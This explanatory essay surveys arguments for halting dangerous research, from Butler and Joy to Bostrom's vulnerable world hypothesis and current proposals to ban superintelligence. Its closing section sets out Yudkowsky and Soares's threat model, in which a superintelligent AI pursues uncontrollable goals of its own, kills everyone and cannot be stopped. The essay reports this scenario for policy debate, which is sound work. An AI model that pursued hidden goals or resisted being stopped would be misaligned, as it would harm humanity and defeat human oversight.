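# Halting Research to Prevent Catastrophe, and the Objection That It Would Bring a New Dark Age

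## What it means to halt or destroy research

Some people argue that humanity should stop certain lines of research, and perhaps destroy what they have already produced, because they could cause an irreversible disaster. Scientists and governments have debated this about nuclear physics, genetic engineering and dangerous viruses, and in the 2020s mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents answer that stopping the growth of knowledge would cost lives, leave people exposed to other dangers and betray the Enlightenment. Some say it would probably bring a new dark age.

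People who argue about halting research often mean different things by it. In the broadest sense, a halt is any deliberate stop to a line of research, whatever its length or legal form. Examples range from a physicist who withholds a paper from publication to a government that sends inspectors to destroy a machine.

### What stops

The most direct kind of halt stops the inquiry itself, so that nobody runs the experiment or learns the answer. Biologists did this to their own work in the 1970s, soon after they learned to splice together DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). They organized a moratorium and later agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) counts this among many cases where people held back a valuable technology out of caution.

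When scientists withhold results, they limit who can see the research but don't stop it. Leo Szilárd and other physicists withheld results in the 1940s so that their nuclear work would not help Germany. As Grace describes the scheme, a journal would check a paper, announce that it existed without giving details, and keep a record of who had found what first, for release later. The physicists in the scheme kept learning, and the United States had an atomic bomb by 1945, so this kind of secrecy may keep a result from an enemy without preventing the weapon from being built.

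A government can also allow research but stop people from building the technology or the facilities it needs. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a moratorium on new data centers, where companies train and run AI, in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to committee on March 25. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill would not require anyone to stop studying AI, though researchers might eventually run short of computers.

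People may also build the device and then not use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, deals with use. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend them or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A halt to use is easy to reverse, because whoever holds the switch or steals the system can turn it back on. That is convenient if the fear turns out to be false, but dangerous if it turns out to be true.

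The strongest measure is destruction. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a much broader bill. Under it, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any AI that counted as superintelligence, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Scripps News reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that companies that broke the law could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction.

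How much destruction would achieve depends on what survives. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a single hidden copy is enough to restore it. Even if every copy is gone, people who remember the method can rebuild the model if they can get the money and the computers. So destroying a model mostly delays the research. To make humanity forget a discovery, someone would have to suppress the published papers and the people who had read them, and the sponsors of this bill are not asking for anything that drastic.

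Real proposals usually combine these acts. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In AI it is also hard to stop the building without stopping the inquiry, because developers make a new model by training it, and that is also largely how they find out what it can do.

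### How long, how much, and who decides

A moratorium, or pause, is meant to end on a set date or once stated conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules.

A proposal's name can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition", but this is a moratorium because it could be lifted once scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. Bans sometimes end too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria in the 1970s and, by Grace's account, allowed them again in the 2000s. A moratorium whose conditions nobody can meet will last as long as any ban.

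Halts vary just as widely in scope. The recombinant DNA guidelines ruled out particular experiments and let the rest of molecular biology continue. The pause in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would cover a large part of a field. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion), and the new department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Casar has told the public that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues for a narrower halt. Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence but let AI work for defence and the economy continue. The broadest halt would stop all science, which none of these campaigners propose.

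Scientists can halt research by agreement, as the biologists did, and a firm can halt its own work alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September 2026 the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A firm binds only itself, however, and OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

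A state can impose a ban on everyone on its territory. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break their ban, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A state needs treaties to extend a ban beyond its borders, and their bill would make it US policy to seek them.

Private saboteurs have no authority over anyone and can only destroy what they can reach. Grace suspects that many people still picture sabotage and terrorism when they hear "slow down AI", and that this puts them off duller options such as lobbying or persuading funders to fund other work. Stigma can also slow research without anyone directing it. Grace's example is scientific research into human intelligence.

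### Catastrophe, and the costs of caution

Whether a halt is worth imposing depends first on the size of the danger. A catastrophic risk threatens serious harm to people across the world, while an existential risk threatens harm from which humanity would never recover. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), does not count a world war with conventional weapons as existential, because humanity could eventually recover, horrible as the war would be. A virus that killed everyone would count. So would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if humanity survived, because Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life.

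Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) narrowed the part of the definition about extinction to *premature* extinction. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only in the heat death of the universe. The added word limits the catastrophe to dying out early.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, since it can do nothing else. A system that could outdo the best chemists, generals and programmers at their own work would. (President Trump has suggested "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, which is a separate matter.)

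Legislators have had trouble defining the AI they would ban, and the definition determines which laboratories would have to close. The Sanders–Casar summary covers AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and companies arguably own systems like that already. According to The Standard, the bill itself sets a higher threshold, requiring that the AI surpass people in most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. A British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel defines the AI by its effects instead of its intelligence. The definition in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) depends on whether a system could damage national security by displacing or subverting human authorities.

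But halting research has an opportunity cost, the benefits that people lose because the research came late or never happened. While the FDA was blocking strep A vaccine trials, the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, by Grace's figures. Some of those deaths are part of the opportunity cost of that halt, but nobody knows how many, because nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine that worked.

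Background risk is the danger that continues while people do without a technology. Grace notes that about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930. Alexander Fleming had noticed two years earlier that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. People had neglected penicillin rather than halted it, but the infections were just as deadly. Background risk overlaps with opportunity cost, but the two aren't equal. The opportunity cost of a halt includes only the part of the danger that the research would have removed. It also includes losses that have little to do with danger, such as lost income.

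### The argument for a halt, and where critics attack it

Stripped of its particulars, the case for halting a line of research has four premises:

1. The research carries a risk of irreversible disaster.
2. A halt would lower that risk.
3. The halt would cost less than it saves.
4. No milder measure would do as well.

If all four premises hold, people should halt the research. The argument depends heavily on the word "irreversible" in premise 1, because people can't repair the damage and write better rules after an irreversible accident, as they can after an ordinary one. Most technologies became safe through that process.

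Let *p* be the probability of disaster if the research continues, *q* the probability under a halt, *L* the loss in a disaster and *C* the cost of the halt. Premise 2 is that *q* is smaller than *p*. Premise 3 is that (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Premise 4 is that no other measure, given its own probability of disaster and its own cost, has a greater net benefit. Only the difference between *p* and *q* counts in favour of the halt. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and a halt in one country would reduce it to 9%. That halt would remove only a tenth of the danger, so someone who fully accepts the 10% estimate can still oppose it.

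Critics who doubt the danger dispute premise 1. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and says the threat comes from the people who control the software, according to Common Dreams. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about who bears the burden of proof. The investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, concedes that nobody knows whether AI will take control, but he argues that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably share human goals either, so developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

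The argument from rivals is an objection to premise 2. If careful developers stop and reckless ones don't, then *q* may be no lower than *p*, and could be higher. Grace reports a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which campaigners would mostly slow the United States, and within it the most careful companies. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, seems to have only this objection to the case. Lord Hunt recounts in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Hassabis said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

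Another objection to premise 2 is that delay is futile because everyone will die a few years later anyway. This objection is much stronger against a short pause than against a ban. Miotti uses a similar argument to support a ban, saying that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat it poses.

Opportunity cost and background risk belong to premise 3. Ralston agrees that advanced AI would save lives but thinks that specialized systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, could provide much of the benefit without the danger. Grace lists a harder objection, that advanced AI might reduce other existential risks by more than the risk it adds. The new dark age objection also falls under premise 3. In its strong form, the objection is that a halt could itself cause an existential catastrophe. A stagnation that humanity never escaped would meet Bostrom's definition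 because it would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

Most of the AI industry's leaders now disagree with the campaigners about premise 4. OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, relies on outside audits. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that measures such as pre-release tests and export controls fall far short, because no foreseeable technical method would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are.

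In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, challenges three premises. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop it first (premise 2), the benefits are great (premise 3) and he believes that people can build AI safely (premise 4). But he is closer to the campaigners than this suggests. In the same essay, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported, he asked for the US government to have the power to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily, which is a power to impose moratoriums.

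No country has yet enacted such a halt. The Sanders–Casar bill reached the Senate on September 23, 2026 and the House a day later. It was still in committee on December 2, when Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech, which Mint covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported on September 15 in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

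## The case for giving up dangerous knowledge

People argued for halts long before anyone could build an AI. Some wanted to destroy machines, and others wanted to close laboratories or leave certain facts undiscovered. Most of them thought knowledge was growing faster than people's ability to handle it safely.

### Butler's machines and the bishop's holiday

Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, described machines as a new kingdom of life in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a New Zealand newspaper printed in June 1863. He wrote that machines descended from simpler machines much as animals descend from simpler animals, except that people did the selecting and the changes came far faster. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that humans would become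 the machines' domestic animals, treated kindly but no longer in charge. His remedy was "war to the death" against every machine, and he argued that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller in a country that has destroyed its machinery. A treatise had set off the revolution there, and a long extract from it appears online as *The Book of Machines Chapter 8*. The treatise's fictional author fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. He wants the process "checked while we can still check it", even if that means destroying machines that are harmless in themselves. In *The Machines*, the chapter that concludes the treatise, he predicts that suddenly giving up steam power would be like doubling the population with no extra food. He still wants to destroy 300 years of improvements,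 though he would have preferred 500.

In *Erewhon*, one writer seriously answers the case against machines by arguing that they are limbs people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot that 500 people can own at once, so people who destroy their machines are maiming themselves. The anti-machine party still wins, after a civil war that is said to have halved the population, and burns every treatise on mechanics to protect the ban. About three centuries later, scholars dig up the fragments and work out what each machine did, but the ban survives because by then nobody wants to rebuild them.

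Butler wasn't recommending any of this. In a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd claim plausible. But later writers have made the same argument seriously. They argue that people should act on the trend before the danger is visible, and accept a large sacrifice now, because later they won't be able to stop.

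Arthur Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, proposed a much milder halt in a sermon in Leeds in September 1927, while the British Association for the Advancement of Science was meeting there. *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* reported his suggestion that human happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily fall if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years and the scientists turned to "recovering the lost art of getting on together". According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he thought human nature was not yet capable of using its new powers safely, and he exempted physiological research. The pause was meant to give people time to improve.

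The New York Times said that he could "hardly have been serious", and the physicist Oliver Lodge compared him to a grandmother who had worried about trains going 40 miles an hour, according to Time's *At Leeds*. *Science Must Go On* reported a better answer from William Bragg, the association's president the following year. Bragg said that a ten-year holiday was impossible because nobody could stop interested people from inquiring, and that modern industry was feeding, clothing and warming millions who would otherwise die.

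The bishop's idea looks less silly in hindsight, but also more harmful. Scientists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938. If laboratories everywhere had closed until 1937 and then resumed where they left off, probably nobody would have had an atomic bomb in the Second World War. But the closure would also have delayed the first sulfa drugs, which German chemists developed in the 1930s to treat bacterial infections. It would also have had to be worldwide, because the neutron was discovered in Cambridge and fission in Berlin.

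### Joy's relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) makes the best-known modern case for giving up knowledge. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his own work might help to build the future he was attacking. He began to worry in 1998, when he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots.

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics with nuclear weapons. Few states have built nuclear weapons, because doing so takes rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities. Joy thought the three technologies would have none of these barriers, so individuals or small groups could cause a disaster with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

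Joy was also worried about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a microscopic robot could make copies of itself. Something that doubles every hour turns from one copy into more than 16 million in a day, so even a small laboratory could cause a huge accident. Joy feared an engineered plague that killed selectively, a species of robots that displaced humans, and "gray goo", the nickname for artificial replicators that the engineer Eric Drexler had warned could reduce all life to dust within days.

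The profit motive also made the new technologies harder to halt. Governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction mostly in their own laboratories and could in principle decide to stop, but companies were developing the new technologies through many small advances that each looked sensible.

Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an immune system of protective nanomachines, and Joy replied that it might malfunction and attack the living world. He concluded that shields against any of these technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. This conclusion is the weakest step in the essay. It may be true of defensive nanomachines, but it is hard to see how monitoring disease outbreaks or filtering indoor air could be as dangerous as a plague.

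The remaining option was relinquishment, in which people would limit the development of technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy never said which kinds. He thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, so he wasn't asking biologists to abandon genetic engineering. Destructive self-replication troubled him most, so research towards it would presumably be the first to stop.

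Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He explained that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. This partly answers the objection that rivals will carry on regardless. If a weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, a leading country that stops developing it may be depriving its rivals of it.

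Inspectors can verify a halt only if they can tell forbidden work from permitted work, and Joy expected this to get harder as the two became more alike. Nuclear tests had been fairly easy to detect because they release radioactivity. For the new technologies, inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy suggested new legal protection for the trade secrets they would see. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He took the Biological Weapons Convention as his model, an awkward choice because that treaty has no inspectors. Negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001.

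The philosopher Max More replied that relinquishment would itself be dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) objected that nobody can judge research in advance. The US defence research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying its contractors expensive computers, and radar was first used in war and later guided airliners. The article recommended waiting to see whether Joy's fears had any basis beyond imagination. But if nobody can judge research in advance, nobody can know that it is safe to continue. Waiting also works only if people can still stop once they see the danger, and Joy argued that they couldn't, because anyone can copy an idea for free.

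Neither side forecast the technology well. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has made it yet. His critic doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines, but they have.

### Jonas's rule

Joy didn't say how probable a disaster must be before people should give something up. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already proposed an answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). Jonas argued that when a technology might bring either great benefits or total ruin, and nobody can say which, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one.

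The rule rests on a duty to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", as *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes it. Jonas thought long-range forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to calculate the odds. He also thought mistakes with modern technology were unusually hard to correct, because large technologies take big steps and gather momentum, whereas evolution takes small steps and can tolerate errors. People may risk their own fortunes, but nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*), because it also belongs to others, most of whom never agreed to the bet.

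Jonas held that even a small chance of human extinction would be enough to justify halting research, however large its benefits.

Jonas did allow people to take such a gamble to avert the worst evil, though never to gain the greatest good. So the hope of longer and richer lives wouldn't justify a risk of extinction, but the hope of preventing extinction from another cause might. Defenders of research can therefore use his rule too, if they can show that a halt would leave humanity open to some other total disaster. If halting and continuing could both lead to total disaster, each has a bad prognosis and the rule can't decide between them. The precautionary principle, which owes a good deal to Jonas, has the same problem.

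### Whether people can improve fast enough

The bishop had hoped that people would become wiser during the ten-year halt to research he proposed. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that ordinary moral progress is too slow.

The argument starts from the claim that harming is easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. There are large exceptions, such as smallpox vaccination, which has saved more lives than any murderer has taken. But that took nearly two centuries and the work of many people, while one person can kill alone and in minutes. As science advances, one person can do more harm, so malicious people become more dangerous even if they stay just as rare.

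Persson and Savulescu concluded that this counts against using drugs or genetic changes to make people cleverer, because cleverer people would speed up science. The objection would be weaker if moral enhancement, perhaps also by biomedical means, accompanied these changes. They admitted that such means were probably a long way off, and they didn't claim that the danger outweighed the benefits of faster science. They called for research into moral enhancement, so their paper supports a halt only indirectly.

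The bioethicist John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that the only reliable ways to make people morally better were traditional methods, such as education and upbringing, and anything that improves thinking in general. Much prejudice rests on false beliefs, and people who reason better are more likely to drop them. If he is right, slowing the growth of knowledge would also slow moral improvement. Harris also feared for freedom. Drawing on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he said that people must be free to fall, because there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who always tries to do right isn't less free than someone who sometimes fails.

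Harris's case seems strong when applied to the prejudices of ordinary people, but weak when applied to the rare person who wants to kill on a huge scale. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members who were trained scientists, and their education made them more dangerous.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made the most careful version of the general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention, discovery or idea, and none can be put back once drawn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

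The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
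- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Many such disasters would not be existential. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes to global governance, and he thought a disaster of that size would. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

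In his main example, "easy nukes", one fact of physics is different, and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the example, Leó Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, wants to keep the easy method secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, but telling them would spread the secret.

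Suppose he then persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists speculate about what the danger might be. Some guess correctly, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. After the first few cities burn, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people who hide these materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to build another bomb.

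Very few people need to be willing to cause a catastrophe for one to happen. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

Easy mass destruction is only one of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes:

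| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it | "Safe first strike": the superpower that attacks first can destroy the other's nuclear weapons and escape retaliation |
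| Type-2b | A great many people each profit from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a process that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Physicists put the chance of the strangelet disaster at close to zero. Bostrom worries that such a calculation could contain a mistake, and he gives a real example. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists had correctly calculated that an atomic explosion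 would not ignite the atmosphere.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals so well that nobody can carry out an act of mass destruction, and build global governance strong enough to bind states.

Persson and Savulescu favour changing people's motives, but this does poorly against easy mass destruction. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon; it might be one or thousands. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, the risk rises with the logarithm of the number of willing people. Moral enhancement that cut the 8,000 to 4,000 would then lower the risk by only about 8%, because the logarithm would fall from 3.9 to 3.6. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the residual would lower the risk by 5 or 10%. Better motives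 would help more in the "safe first strike" case, where only a few governments have to become more peaceful.

Bostrom expects most of the protection to come from policing and global governance together, which he thinks would control most vulnerabilities and let research safely continue. The policing could require constant surveillance of everyone, which he concedes might help tyrants. Global governance could make states dismantle weapons or cut emissions. He does not say whether the protection would be worth its dangers.

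He calls restricting technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising". Inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere in the world. He considers that unrealistic, and he thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

He does support giving up particular lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bombs easier to build. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, they are safer if the defence arrives before the weapon. But this can't solve the problem alone if attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders.

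### A halt or better governance

The hypothesis predicts devastation if development continues and the world stays semi-anarchic. Changing either condition would be enough to avoid that outcome, so the hypothesis by itself doesn't favour a halt over better governance.

Another problem with a general halt is that enforcing it would require much the same policing and coordination that the world now lacks. If states had those powers, they could in most cases use them against the misuse of technology and let research go on, so they would have little need for a worldwide ban on invention.

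That reasoning doesn't apply to narrow halts, because stopping a line of research can take much less power than policing its results. Before a discovery, a government has to watch only the laboratories that might make it, but afterwards, in the "easy nukes" case, it has to watch everyone who owns a battery.

A halt might also give people time to build better institutions. International agreements can take decades, while Bostrom thinks a new danger could strike with only hours or days of warning. But slower research makes inventions safer only if people use the time to get better at handling them or at choosing which to leave alone. If each invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand inventions is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. Inventing at half the speed would double the time those inventions take, but by itself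 would leave the chance of survival at 37%.

Governance helps least against hidden dangers such as the strangelets. By Bostrom's definition, even well-coordinated governments would judge such an experiment worthwhile and run it. People would survive only if they had given up the research without clear evidence of danger. Jonas's rule could support giving it up, but following the rule would also mean giving up many harmless experiments.

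Some discoveries may also be too dangerous for any government to tolerate. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether people will find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Defences would reduce the harm from many of them, as immunity does with a virus. But if anyone could easily make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, he writes, the only protection would probably be to suppress the science that made it possible. Nielsen finds the black hole implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines of the kind that Joy feared.

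A narrow halt also requires somebody to recognize the dangerous research in time. In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, so he suggests imagining balls with textures that give some clue. Uranium enrichment is easy to recognize as dangerous because everybody knows what the product can do. The clues in 1933 were much worse. Szilárd thought of the chain reaction on the day he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A committee deciding that week which physics was too dangerous to pursue would probably have consulted Rutherford and let nuclear research continue.

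## The case for banning research on superintelligence

In 1933 almost nobody could have told which line of physics would lead to a bomb. Superintelligence is easier to see coming, because companies have announced that they are trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that it was "now in sight", according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

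Most people who want to ban superintelligence research do not object to other scientific research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI for almost two decades.

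Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as an exception mainly because they think that one built by anyone, anywhere, could kill everybody, so a treaty that failed even once would have failed completely. By contrast, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, and the world has survived its failure to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building bombs.

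They also doubt that people could protect themselves in the usual way, by building defences as the danger grows. Some attacks, perhaps including engineered diseases, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Programmers might eventually secure all critical software against AI hackers, but the hackers could arrive before that work is finished.

Nobody can tell at what point AI development becomes dangerous. Physicists can calculate how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction, but developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. So Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point.

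### From a six-month pause to an indefinite ban

The demand first drew wide attention in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared rules strict enough to make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

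Six months seems a very short time to write such rules, and Yudkowsky said so that same month in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, with no exception for militaries, and to enforce the halt by airstrike if necessary. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as training methods improved.

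The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, has no time limit either, but it applies only to superintelligence. Lifting the prohibition would require both broad scientific agreement that the work is safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", so the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists declared it safe. That makes sense because the campaigners worry about more than extinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists lost jobs and lost civil liberties. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

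Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the total later passed 134,000. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and several Nobel laureates. In a US poll the institute released at the same time, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development.

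Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says this is only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But as long as nobody knows what those measures would be, requiring them would have much the same effect as a ban.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

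1. Unless someone stops them, companies will eventually build AI that is smarter than all of humanity together.
2. This AI will pursue goals of its own.
3. With current methods, developers can't control what those goals are.
4. Almost any goals it might have would lead it to kill everyone, if only as a side effect.
5. People would be unable to stop it.
6. They would not get a second try.

Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

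When the authors say that an AI would "want" something, they mean it as we might say that a chess program wants to win, without implying that it has feelings about its goals (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The program defends its queen and sets traps because these moves help it win. The authors expect that training an AI to succeed at any hard task will make it pursue goals in the same way.

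Developers can't write goals directly into an AI. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that an automatic process has adjusted, and nobody can read them and tell how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children, but produced people who crave ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with very strange goals. It might kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the oxygen or to stop them from building a rival.

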